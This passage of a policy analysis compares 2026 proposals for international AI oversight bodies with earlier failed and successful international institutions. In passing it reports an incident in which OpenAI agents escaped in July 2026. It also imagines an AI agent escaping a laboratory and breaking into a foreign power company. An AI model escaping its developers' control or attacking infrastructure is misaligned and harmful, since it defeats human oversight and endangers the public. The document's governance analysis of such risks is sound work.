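An AI board modeled on the FSB would also need a similar membership. The FSB's rules work because its members include the regulators of almost all the largest banks, including those in the United States and China. Those regulators already had power over the banks when G20 leaders set up the FSB. An AI board without the United States would lack the home government of most of the leading developers, and many of its members would have no regulator able to act on its advice.

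Carney has also taken the idea to China. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November, the day after he met President Xi Jinping, he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). The Canadian account of the meeting with Xi mentions an agreement to strengthen cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). AFP reported that Carney suggested ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. On 3 December Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that the board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

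### The Støre–Stubb paper

On 23 September the Wall Street Journal reported that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, had written a two-page paper proposing a global supervisory regime. This is probably the closest of the autumn's plans to an agency, because someone would have to do the supervising. The proposal goes further than the 20-country call that Stubb's office published two days earlier.

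The two-page paper states an aim but does not settle who would vote or who could enter a laboratory, the questions that caused trouble in most of the earlier negotiations. However, two heads of state or government sponsor its idea of supervision, while none sponsored OpenAI's similar idea in 2023.

### The Paris Call

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, and four research and campaign groups, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded. Neither Google nor any Chinese company was on the first list, but others can still sign.

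The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that people lose control of a model. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold test methods and stress-test results. They also pointed to the network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as a way to make results easier to compare.

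Test results are hard to compare without a standard format. Suppose one institute finds that a model completes 12 of 100 hacking tasks and another finds that it completes 6 of 20. The rates are 12% and 30%, but the second test is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and the first is compatible with 7% to 20%. The two results may be consistent, and readers can only tell if both institutes publish how many tasks they used and how hard those were.

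Companies that signed also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. How much this requires of them depends on those standards. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the most important authority is the American government, which did not sign and has so far preferred voluntary review.

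Only two of the ten companies, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, are based in countries whose governments were on the first list of signatories. The other eight made a public promise that their own governments have not agreed to enforce. The promise may still be worth something, since it is specific enough that journalists and customers can easily criticize a company that breaks it.

The Paris Call is a set of voluntary rules. It is weaker than the September call in one respect, because its framework builds on existing networks while the earlier text referred to a new institution. But it has the support of France, which did not sign in September, and of two of the companies that build the most capable models.

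### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told reporters in New York in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" of a worldwide AI agreement because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He said he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and planned to assure President Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

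His tone was more urgent by 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' committees. He read out part of a letter in which the institute warned him that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without people.

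UK Prime Minister Burnham has proposed the Manchester Compact, named after the city that will host the 2027 summit. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four guardrails: people should be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check that systems are safe, and safeguards should prevent misuse. Burnham is asking other governments to accept these guardrails, but none has to yet. The AI Security Institute is due to publish standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami.

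As described so far, the compact would be a rule rather than a body. Leaders would adopt it at a meeting, and each government would choose whether to carry it out at home. Burnham suggested that the institute could help with the independent checks the compact would need. That is reasonable for companies that already work with the institute, but hardly for Chinese companies.

Unlike the other sponsors, Britain hosts the headquarters of one of the world's leading AI laboratories, Google DeepMind, so Parliament could require the company to report incidents or submit to tests. But the government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from MPs (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

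Britain has some reason to wait for the G20 before legislating. A British law would cover little of the work done in California, and Google could move some of its research abroad. An early law might also annoy the American government before negotiations start. But if the G20 cannot agree, Britain will have gone a year without an agreement or a law. A short law applying the four guardrails to developers in Britain would probably help the compact, since Burnham could then ask other leaders to do what Britain had already done. The government is already taking this approach to cybersecurity, with a bill that would require operators of essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

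In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the London research institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. This is hard to dispute, because Burnham's stated aim is for people to keep control of the most capable systems, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them.

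### The American request to the G20

The United States has been trying all autumn to stop the G20 from establishing new AI oversight bodies. A White House official said on 1 September that Washington would press members not to do so, as ministers gathered in North Carolina for the first of several meetings before the Miami summit, due on 14 and 15 December. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, citing Reuters, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Michael Kratsios hosted the meeting, which Sam Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person and Elon Musk joined by video. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

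Stan thinks the request is effective because it concerns procedure. Washington does not have to defend any particular rule, or the lack of one, if nobody creates a body that could write rules. The G20 cannot compel its members, but national governments quote the language its leaders agree on, and a sentence opposing new institutions would be especially awkward for Canada's board.

The United States belongs to the FSB, which the G20 created and which has no legal power over American banks. The same week, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. He said the risks of advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). American officials could reply that banks had already caused a worldwide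 crisis when governments founded the FSB, and that AI has not caused one. That explains why it was easier to act in 2009, but it is a weak argument for waiting.

There is still some room for agreement, because the request is about bodies and Burnham is asking mainly for rules. The United States may accept voluntary principles, as it did in New Delhi in February, if they come without a secretariat. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because Washington could see a permanent team of foreign testers as an oversight body under another name.

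Past G20 texts are mildly encouraging. *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) found a consistently cooperative approach to AI across nine years of documents and successive presidencies, even while Washington and Beijing were competing elsewhere. It also found that the texts left the underlying economic power largely unexamined. That may be part of the reason governments could agree on them, but a compact on controlling the most advanced models would affect that power.

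The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States could also block the compact next year. Burnham could still go ahead without US support, as the other members did in November 2025, when they adopted a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg although the United States had boycotted the summit. But the compact would then lack the country he most wanted to persuade.

### The US–China channel

While discouraging new institutions, the United States made its own arrangement with China. After a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a way to communicate about AI incidents and discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with a dialogue on AI scheduled for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).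 The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details.

This creates a line of communication and a meeting. It sets no rules for companies and gives neither side a right to check what the other reports. It is useful for preventing misunderstandings. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials who saw only the attack might take it for an American military operation. A quick call from Washington, with technical details that Chinese engineers could compare with their own records, might prevent retaliation.

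The call depends on Washington knowing what happened. In March, Chatham House (2026) recommended diplomatic back-channels like the "red phones" of the Cold War. It noted that private companies control most of the data on AI's capabilities and failures, and recommended that they share more information with governments. A government can warn its rival only as fast as its own companies report to it, so a duty to report incidents, as in Burnham's compact, would make the channel more useful even if the two powers never joined the compact.

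Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make relations more durable. That is plausible, though a channel between two governments can close quickly if relations worsen. Such a channel also leaves other countries with only the information that Washington and Beijing choose to share.

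### Starting without the leading powers

The five plans differ in how much they could affect the American companies that lead the field.

| Plan | What it would create | Reach over American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's technology stability board | A body without a treaty | Only those that volunteer their models, unless the US joins |
| Støre–Stubb paper | Probably a body with supervisory powers | None without US consent |
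| Paris Call | Voluntary rules | Promises from those that signed |
| Manchester Compact | Voluntary rules adopted at a summit | Indirect, through national governments |
| US–China channel | A line of communication and meetings | Whatever Washington learns and shares |

The argument for starting without the United States and China rests partly on the size of the market outside them. If Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU asked for the same tests, few developers would want to give up so large a market. The EU's AI Act is already in force, and American companies have to follow it for models they sell in Europe, even though the United States had no vote on it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, although Meta refused. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that middle powers other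 than Britain increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help them.

Suppose a developer earns $6 billion a year in the coalition's countries and the tests cost it $50 million. It would pay for the tests to keep selling there. But if testing also delayed sales of a new model by a month, the company might lose up to $500 million, ten times the cost of the tests. Companies would therefore care much more about how quickly the board works than about its fees, and slow testing would give them a reason to release new models there last.

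If companies sold their models in coalition countries last, the coalition's market rules would lose much of their purpose. A model that helps someone design a cyberattack is just as dangerous to a hospital in Toronto even if the company has released it only in the United States. Market rules would also not cover accidents inside a company, such as OpenAI's July breakout. A coalition could protect its own consumers from faulty products, but it would have little influence on the accidents and misuse that prompted most of these plans.

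In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, concludes that regulation is urgent but that Europe will have to follow the lead of the United States. He is probably right about control of the most capable systems, since no other government can order the leading American laboratories to stop a training run. The case for following the United States is weaker on tests and incident reports, where it has no settled rules.

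A coalition might also change what the United States wants, as the founding of IRENA did in 2009. The United States would have more to lose by joining an AI board than by joining IRENA, because the board would deal mainly with American companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI have already signed the Paris Call, OpenAI has proposed a coalition, and American governments tend to listen to their leading companies.

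The coalition's members would do best to begin with work that is useful even if the two powers never join, such as common test methods, a standard incident report and perhaps an FSB-style yearly list of the developers whose failures could do the most harm abroad. They could publish that list without anyone's permission. Canada's plan to evaluate models before release should come later, because a board that tested only the models companies chose to submit could make the untested ones look safer than they are.

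The wording the leaders adopt in Miami will affect how much of this work Britain can attempt in the G20. If they accept the American request, Burnham will begin Britain's presidency by trying to reopen a question the other leaders have just settled.

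## The obstacles compared, and how the AI proposals stand against them

The table compares the six earlier cases with the four AI ones. The last column shows how many years passed from the first official proposal to the listed outcome, or to December 2026 for cases still open.

| Case | Sponsor | Main opponents | Source of money | Rival bodies | Powers sought | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
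| Atomic authority | United States | Soviet Union | Never settled | None | Own mines and plants, punish violators | Rejected; smaller IAEA in 1957 | 3½ (1946–49) |
| Computation centre | France, then UNESCO | None, but the US and Britain stayed out | Small dues | National centres, later UNESCO | Research, a shared computer | Opened late; closed in 1988 | 15½ (1946–61) |
| World environment organisation | France, Germany, later the EU and African Union | US, Russia, China | Dues | UNEP, treaty secretariats | Agency status | UNEP's council opened to all states | 23 (1989–2012) |
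| Biological weapons inspectors | Britain, South Africa and other treaty members | US; Russia, China and Iran on key terms | Dues | None | Visits, investigations | Rejected; tiny support unit in 2006 | 7 (1994–2001) |
| Medical research treaty | WHO expert group | US, EU, Japan | 0.01% of each country's GDP | None | Binding minimum for spending | Observatory and pilot projects | 4 (2012–16) |
| Health threats council | Independent Panel | None in the open | Fund of $10 billion a year | WHO | Allocate money, hold leaders to account | Smaller Pandemic Fund, no council | 5 so far |
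| UN AI panel and dialogue | Secretary-General and his advisers | US | No budget; gifts | WAICO, in part | Reports, meetings | Both at work in 2026 | 2 (2023–25) |
| WAICO | China | None inside; the West stayed out | Probably China | UN panel and dialogue | Training, standards | 38 signatories, almost certainly not in force | 1 to signature |
| AI inspection agency | Researchers and companies | US | Never settled | National AI institutes | Inspect data centres, test models | No government draft | 3½ so far |
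| Coalition plans | Canada, France, Britain, Norway, Finland | US | Small or unsettled | Network of AI institutes | Tests, incident reports, in one version supervision | One voluntary declaration | Under 1 |

The two successful proposals were for bodies that could only give advice. IRENA took twenty years from Hermann Scheer's first proposal but just over two years from its first preparatory conference, and the chemicals panel took three years.

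The column on powers comes closest to predicting the outcome. The atomic authority, the biological weapons inspectors and the research treaty would each have let outsiders control or examine something inside a powerful country, and in each case a country that would have been affected refused. But the other three earlier proposals involved weaker powers and still failed. Nobody campaigned against the computing centre or the threats council, and the environment agency that Europe and Africa wanted in 2012 would have had little more authority over governments than UNEP has. Their limited powers removed a reason to refuse them, but too few governments needed them, because national computing centres, UNEP or the WHO already did part of the work.

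### The consent of the great powers

Most of the earlier proposals lacked the support of at least one great power. Whether a proposal could succeed without it depended on what the body was meant to do. An advisory body can work without a reluctant government, but inspectors need its cooperation, and the sites they most need to inspect are usually in the great powers.

The UN's AI panel is fairly safe from American hostility. Its members work from existing research, so they can keep writing without help from American officials. WAICO can train engineers from Togo even if the US government objects, though its technical standards will matter less if the leading American companies ignore them. Canada, France and Britain can agree on common tests and on a form for reporting incidents, but none of them can order a Californian company to hand over an unreleased model. The inspection agency is in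 the worst position, because most of the data centres and models its inspectors would need to see are in the United States and China.

In the earlier cases, some governments dropped their objections much sooner than others. The Soviet Union objected to Eisenhower's proposed agency, the IAEA, in 1954 and joined the talks in 1955. The United States signed IRENA's treaty five months after skipping the founding conference, but it has been reluctant about an environment agency under every president since 1989. One difference is that the sponsors of the IAEA and IRENA started drafting without the reluctant government, which then had to choose between some influence and none. Supporters of an environment organisation mostly sought agreement across the whole UN, so a government lost nothing by refusing.

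Nobody has yet tried to draft an AI inspection treaty without the United States. Britain, France and Canada could write a text and practise inspections in their own data centres, which would give a later American government something definite to join. But the United States would have less reason to join than it had with IRENA in 2009, because IRENA required almost nothing of countries that joined late, while an AI inspectorate would spend much of its time on American companies.

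An open refusal also hides other governments' doubts. The American speech on biological weapons in 2001 hid those of China and Iran. China can likewise praise the UN's role in AI as long as American opposition keeps anyone from asking to visit a Chinese laboratory. Looking only at the American position therefore understates the political obstacle to an inspection agency. A sponsor could learn more by asking Beijing for a trial visit to one data centre, like the visits several governments arranged at their own sites during the biological weapons talks.

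### Money

Cost played little part in the defeat of the atomic authority or the biological weapons inspectors. The research treaty was entirely about money, and the United States objected mainly to who would control it. Other bodies were hurt by a lack of money after they were founded. The computing centre was too poor to do anything that would attract members, and IRENA froze its spending before its treaty was in force.

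Compulsory dues do not fully protect a body from losing funding, as the IAEA found in 2026. Having many funders seems to help more, since the WHO survived the loss of its largest one, whereas IBI closed after losing its three main ones.

An AI inspectorate would be fairly cheap. The IAEA budgeted €171.4 million for verification in 2026 and inspects a little over 1,300 facilities, or roughly €130,000 each. If an AI agency monitored 100 large data centres, and each cost ten times as much to inspect as a nuclear site, it would need about €130 million a year. A group of rich countries could pay that without the United States or China, but they would have little reason to if the inspectors could not enter the sites that matter. Funding therefore depends mostly on political agreement to give inspectors access.

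The UN panel is the shortest of money, because it has no budget. WAICO will probably get enough from one government. The coalition plans are in the best financial position, because their sponsors are rich and a small secretariat costs little.

Governments could also charge the developers. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of sales would raise $100 million, and companies could not withhold it when they disliked a finding, as they could a donation. Each government would have to impose the levy by national law, so a coalition could tax only sales in its own markets.

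Paying good staff may be harder than paying for an office. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray argues that international bodies compete for talented people, and that those with capable staff who are free to act stay active while the others drift. One of her examples is CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation with its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana. Consultants reported in 2012 that its young professionals tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs. An AI body would compete with AI companies, which pay far more than any international organisation. National institutes could lend it staff for a year or two, but then it would depend on the governments that lent them.

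Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, advises governments to ask whether a struggling body lacks the capacity to act or whether its members do not want it to. More money can add capacity, but it cannot settle a disagreement between members, and a new design cannot replace their consent. The UN's AI panel mainly lacks capacity, which a few donors could supply. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have met for decades without agreeing on inspectors, and a larger secretariat would not change that. An AI inspection agency would face unwilling members from the start.

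### Existing bodies

Older organisations that felt threatened delayed IRENA for years, helped to end IBI, and gave governments an alternative to the threats council. But the evidence on mandate overlap is mixed. The International Energy Agency resisted IRENA several times and lost. UNESCO won against IBI because IBI's main funders could switch to UNESCO's programme, while most of IRENA's members could not switch to the energy agency. Overlap seems most dangerous to a new body when an older one can give governments much the same thing for less. It can also be a convenient argument against a new body, as it was for the American officials who rejected the biological weapons body in 2001.

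*Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, 2013) offers a general explanation of why older bodies have this advantage. A government facing a new problem first considers using the institution that already handles such problems, then selecting another existing one, then changing the rules of one, and finally creating a new one. Because governments have limited time and knowledge, they stop at the first option that seems good enough instead of comparing all four to find the best. If a new virus appears, for example, they take it to the WHO. They consider the later options only when the current arrangement clearly fails, and they rarely get as far as creating a new institution.

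The theory fits several of the earlier cases well. In 2012 governments changed UNEP's council instead of founding an agency, and in 2022 the WHO's board set up a committee on emergencies instead of a council of leaders. The theory was built and tested on trade and commercial disputes, so its fit with cases from health and the environment is some evidence that it applies more widely.

WAICO fits the theory less well. China proposed it a month before governments had agreed on the terms of the UN's panel, so nobody could yet say the panel had failed. China presumably wanted influence it would not have had in an older body. IRENA raises a similar difficulty, because the International Energy Agency was good enough for Britain and Japan but not for Germany or Kenya. The theory works best when governments broadly agree on whether the present arrangement is failing, and on AI they do not. The United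 States leads the field and is fairly content with national control, while countries that buy their AI abroad have more reason to want an alternative.

No single body owns AI, so a new agency would probably face resistance from many small bodies rather than one powerful one. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how governments put AI on the agendas of existing organisations such as UNESCO and the OECD, and also set up new forums for AI alone. Companies and other groups take part, but governments keep the final say, including over how to carry out the non-binding commitments they make. Natorski also reports that Maas and Villalobos had mapped 47 proposals for AI institutions. His account stops in mid-2025, before WAICO and the UN panel existed.

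The number of interested parties is growing quickly, as it did in environmental policy after 1972. An agency founded in 2023 could have had advanced AI largely to itself, but one founded in 2027 would have to reach agreements with the UN panel, WAICO, the network of national institutes, the EU's regulators and possibly Canada's board. The institutes matter most to an inspection agency because they already test models and may not want to give that up. The IAEA and Euratom divided their inspections in Western Europe, but they had to negotiate how to do it.

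### How typical the cases are

The six earlier cases are all failures that somebody thought worth writing about, so they can't show how often proposals fail. Suppose governments had seriously backed 100 proposals and 70 had become working bodies. A study of six failures and two successes would give a failure rate of 75%, when the true rate was 30%. Comparing proposals that met the same obstacle is safer than counting outcomes, so IRENA and the OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, are useful cases. The OPCW shows that governments, even those of the United States and Russia, sometimes accept intrusive inspectors.

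Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) argues in *Death of international organizations* that most scholars have the opposite bias. They study a few bodies that lasted, such as NATO, and conclude that international organisations hardly ever die. To check this, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni listed 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and recorded what had become of each by 2015. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. An organisation counted as dead if its members had dissolved, merged or replaced it, or if it had been inactive for ten years.

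Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, compiled a similar list of informal bodies such as the G20, which have neither a treaty nor a secretariat. Gray (2018) studied 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members, and estimated how much the members of each should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared language, border or colonial past. Gray called an organisation a "zombie" if it still met but its members traded less than the estimate.

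| Study | Bodies counted | Number | Dead | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Formal organisations founded 1815–2005 | 561 | 39% | Average age at death 23 years; half of the deaths came within 20 years |
| Vabulas and Snidal | Informal bodies founded since 1815 | 149 | 13% | 24% gained a treaty, a secretariat or both |
| Gray | Economic organisations, 1948–2013 | 70 | About 10% | About 38% "zombies" |

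The figures look inconsistent mainly because the researchers measured different things. Of the 218 dead organisations on Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list, 61 had a successor and 40 merged with another body. Only 110, or about 20% of all 561, are known to have been dissolved, expired or faded away with no formal successor. Informal bodies look healthier partly because most are young, as Vabulas and Snidal point out. Gray's test is harsh. If members were expected to trade $10 billion and traded $9 billion, their organisation counts as a zombie that year, even if a war or a bad harvest caused the shortfall. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list of dead organisations misses zombies, because an office that holds an occasional meeting counts as alive.

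Only one of the six failures, the computing centre, can appear in data of this kind, because the other five never opened. It looks ordinary in that it lasted 26 years after its convention entered into force, close to the average, and ended in dissolution, one of the two most common ways for such bodies to end. The lists leave out every proposal that failed before a body was founded, so nobody can use them to check whether refusal by a great power is the usual cause of failure. They are also of little use for judging UNEP or the UN's AI panel, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded bodies set up by other international bodies.

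The study does help estimate an AI body's chances of survival once it opened. Holding other features constant, technical and scientific organisations had about a 40% lower risk of ending at any given age than economic ones. Security organisations, which include those for disarmament, had about an 80% higher risk than economic ones of ending without a successor. Each extra member was associated with a risk about 3% lower, though this may be partly because successful bodies attract members. A body for training and standards, like WAICO, would belong to the lower-risk technical group. An inspectorate would be more like the disarmament bodies, and its members would be more likely to abandon it when relations between them broke down.

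Governments now create fewer formal intergovernmental organisations. Abbott, Green and Keohane report in *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance* that the formation of such organisations fell by some 20% early this century. Their explanation draws on research into how populations of businesses grow. A new type of organisation spreads quickly while it has little competition, then slows as its field fills up. Treaty organisations are also slow and expensive to negotiate, and the same 193 states have to staff and pay for each one. Meanwhile, private bodies that set and check standards, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, multiplied because they are cheap to found. Private auditors of AI models may spread in the same way.

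The published version of their paper, *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (2016), tests the explanation only on climate policy. They chose that field because they expected the explanation to fit it, so the test can show that the explanation is plausible but can't prove it.

Informal bodies have grown fast since the 1980s. They make up a third of the international organisations now operating, by a looser definition than Vabulas and Snidal's that includes any body founded on a non-binding text (*The new terrain of global governance*). Security is the main subject of 32% of the informal bodies Vabulas and Snidal count, but only 4% of the formal ones. Informal groups let governments keep their discussions secret and stay free to act, which is much of what Washington wants in AI. The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact therefore fit a wider trend.

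WAICO is more unusual, because it has a treaty and will have a permanent secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal observe that African governments have been slower than others to join informal bodies, and suggest that these governments prefer formal ones, which can offer technical help, aid and jobs. At least 13 African countries are among WAICO's founders, which fits that pattern.

Canada's board is unlikely to grow into a treaty organisation, though some of its supporters may hope it will. Only 11 of the 149 informal bodies (7%) ever gained both a treaty and a secretariat, and the change took more than 20 years on average.

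### Reasons why AI may be different

The strongest argument for expecting a better result in AI is that so few players lead the field. A handful of companies in two countries build most of the leading models, so an agreement would need far fewer signatures to be useful than a climate treaty does. But the result depends on what the leaders want. In 1946 only two governments mattered, and they could not agree. In 1990 the same two agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and a worldwide treaty with inspectors followed within three years. With so few players in AI, either leading government can block an inspection system on its own.

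AI also changes much faster than diplomats work. If a treaty signed in 2027 took as long to enter into force as the computation centre's did, it would take effect in 2037. At IRENA's speed it would take effect in the middle of 2028, still several generations of models later. Abbott and colleagues warn that conditions may have changed by the time a slow-growing organisation opens, as happened with the computation centre. An AI treaty should therefore let a technical committee set and revise thresholds and test methods without new ratifications.

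Fast change could also make a bargain easier. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) report in the conclusion of their book that governments agree fairly quickly when they cannot foresee how much they stand to lose from a new arrangement, and quarrel later, when they want to change it. Few governments can say who will lead in AI in ten years, so an early agreement might be easier than a late one. But the United States and China, whose agreement matters most, probably both expect to be among the leaders.

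AI companies have asked for rules, and other industries have supported international rules before. The American chemical industry backed inspections for chemical weapons, and even the drug companies accepted much of the biological weapons protocol before the US government rejected all of it. So an industry's support helps only if its home government is willing. AI companies are asking for more international cooperation than the US government wants, but less than an inspection agency would involve. Their requests would be more persuasive if they offered inspectors something specific, such as access to models before release.

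### One agency or many bodies

Chesterman and Hall (2026) make the best recent case for founding an agency at once, though both took part in the UN advisory body that decided against one in 2024. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published during the first UN dialogue in July, they argue that AI develops faster than governments can legislate and that national rules are diverging. They add that companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny, and that most countries have no say in rules they will end up importing.

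Chesterman and Hall's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would be much less powerful than its name suggests. It would keep a shared body of evidence and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments learn to regulate and give them a trusted place to exchange information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model, and Chesterman and Hall do not mention inspectors. The network of national AI institutes would supply much of the expertise. A coalition of willing states, perhaps including Britain, France, Singapore, India, Japan and the Gulf states, would begin without waiting for a universal treaty. The agency would eventually need the United States and China, but its start would not depend on them.

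This is close to how IRENA began, and judging by the earlier cases, it could work. Its weakest part is the exchange of information about risks, because the companies that know most are American and would take part voluntarily. Chesterman and Hall answer that the real conflict is between governments, on either side of the East–West divide, and private companies. They are right that no government knows enough about what the laboratories are doing. But governments stopped the earlier proposals far more than companies did, and American and Chinese officials disagree in public about who should make the rules.

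Huw Roberts and colleagues argued the opposite in a 2024 article in the journal International Affairs. They thought a powerful new body would face two problems. Governments compete over AI, which makes them unwilling to accept common limits, and the international institutions through which they would have to cooperate already work badly. They preferred to strengthen the loose collection of bodies that already deal with AI by coordinating them better and giving them more capacity.

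Their diagnosis has held up well, given the American position in 2026. Their remedy also costs less and can start sooner. Its weakness is that the existing bodies are mostly good at setting principles but have little expertise in the most capable models. Coordinating UNESCO with the OECD would not give either one people who can test whether a model could help make a biological weapon. The national institutes have such people, so their network is probably the most useful existing body to strengthen.

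The dispute predates ChatGPT. In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to assess whether governments should put AI under one organisation. A central body would have more political weight and save governments from attending many forums. It could also be slow and brittle, and its founders would have to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but being stuck with a bad one might be worse than having none. They expected AI governance to remain split among many bodies for now, and wanted researchers to monitor whether those bodies organised themselves.

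Six years later, the results are mixed. Without direction from a central authority, the institutes have begun to agree on how to measure models. But the scattered system has not been enough for incidents, because in September 2026 Yoshua Bengio still had to ask the Security Council for a common definition of an incident. Incident reporting is a coherent task that loses much of its value if each country does it differently, and governments could give it to one small body without settling anything else. Training for poorer countries suffers less from having several providers, and WAICO and the UN can both offer it.

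Chesterman and Hall are closer to Roberts and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. If the institutes' network got a permanent secretariat and admitted more countries, one side could call it a new agency and the other a stronger existing body. They would still disagree about what it should become. An agency with a founding treaty would be a better base for later inspections, as the IAEA was when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it its largest task. But it would take longer to set up, and a flawed voting rule would be much harder to correct.

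### Whether it takes a crisis

Many people who work on AI expect governments to act only after a disaster, and some research supports this. Jupille and colleagues think governments are most likely to create institutions after the existing system breaks down or a major crisis occurs, and cite the founding of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and NATO after the Second World War. Abbott and colleagues write that shocks and scandals turn vague dissatisfaction into effective demand. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, the number of new organisations rose sharply just after each world war.

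Crises also destroy organisations. Of the 47 that existed just before the First World War, 16 did not survive the war or its aftermath. The survivors had on average twice as many members as those that died. In the 1940s 29% of existing organisations died, compared with 5% in the 1980s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, again identifies outside shocks as a leading factor. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would almost certainly end any hope of an AI inspectorate for years.

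The earlier cases offer little support for the simple argument that disasters lead governments to create new bodies. Hiroshima prompted the 1946 plan but did not make Stalin accept it, and the IAEA opened twelve years after the bombing without another nuclear catastrophe. After Ebola, governments ignored a proposal for a leaders' council. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed people in the United States within months of its refusal to accept the inspection body, and President Bush still did not want it. COVID-19, the worst health crisis in a century, produced a modest fund and a treaty that no country can yet sign. IRENA, the chemicals panel and WAICO did not need a disaster.

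Crises seem to bring about change more easily when there is already an organisation to build on. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led to a stronger IAEA, although the new inspection powers took six years to agree and remain voluntary. In 2009 G20 leaders could set up the Financial Stability Board quickly because a looser forum of the same officials had been meeting for ten years. The Pandemic Fund opened within months because the World Bank was already there to run it.

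A body that is doing very little can be useful for the same reason. Gray's example in the 2026 brief is the organisation that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe. It lost its purpose when the aid ran out in the 1950s, and a plan to turn it into a free trade area failed, but its members kept meeting. In 1961 they converted it into the OECD, with new tasks such as economic reviews and data collection. If they had closed it in 1958 to save money, they would have had to negotiate a new organisation from scratch.

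The serious AI incidents so far fit this pattern. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, and by mid-November governments had held a Security Council meeting, issued the September call and the Paris Call, and agreed on a channel between Washington and Beijing, but they had not created a standing body. A worse incident might lead to one, but much would depend on whom governments blamed. If an American model caused deaths abroad, other countries would demand inspections, and Washington might become more secretive, as accused governments often do. If criminals used a stolen model against several countries at once, including the United States and China, an agreement would be easier because both would be victims.

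Chesterman and Hall write that if governments wait for the first AI crisis before they build serious institutions, "we will already have failed". They are right about the danger of waiting, and history adds a practical reason to start early. Leaders' attention lasts a year or two after a disaster, which is too short to write a treaty, train inspectors and agree on tests, but may be long enough to give new powers to people who have already done that work together. The network of national institutes is the closest thing AI has to the finance officials' forum of 1999, and China is not in it.
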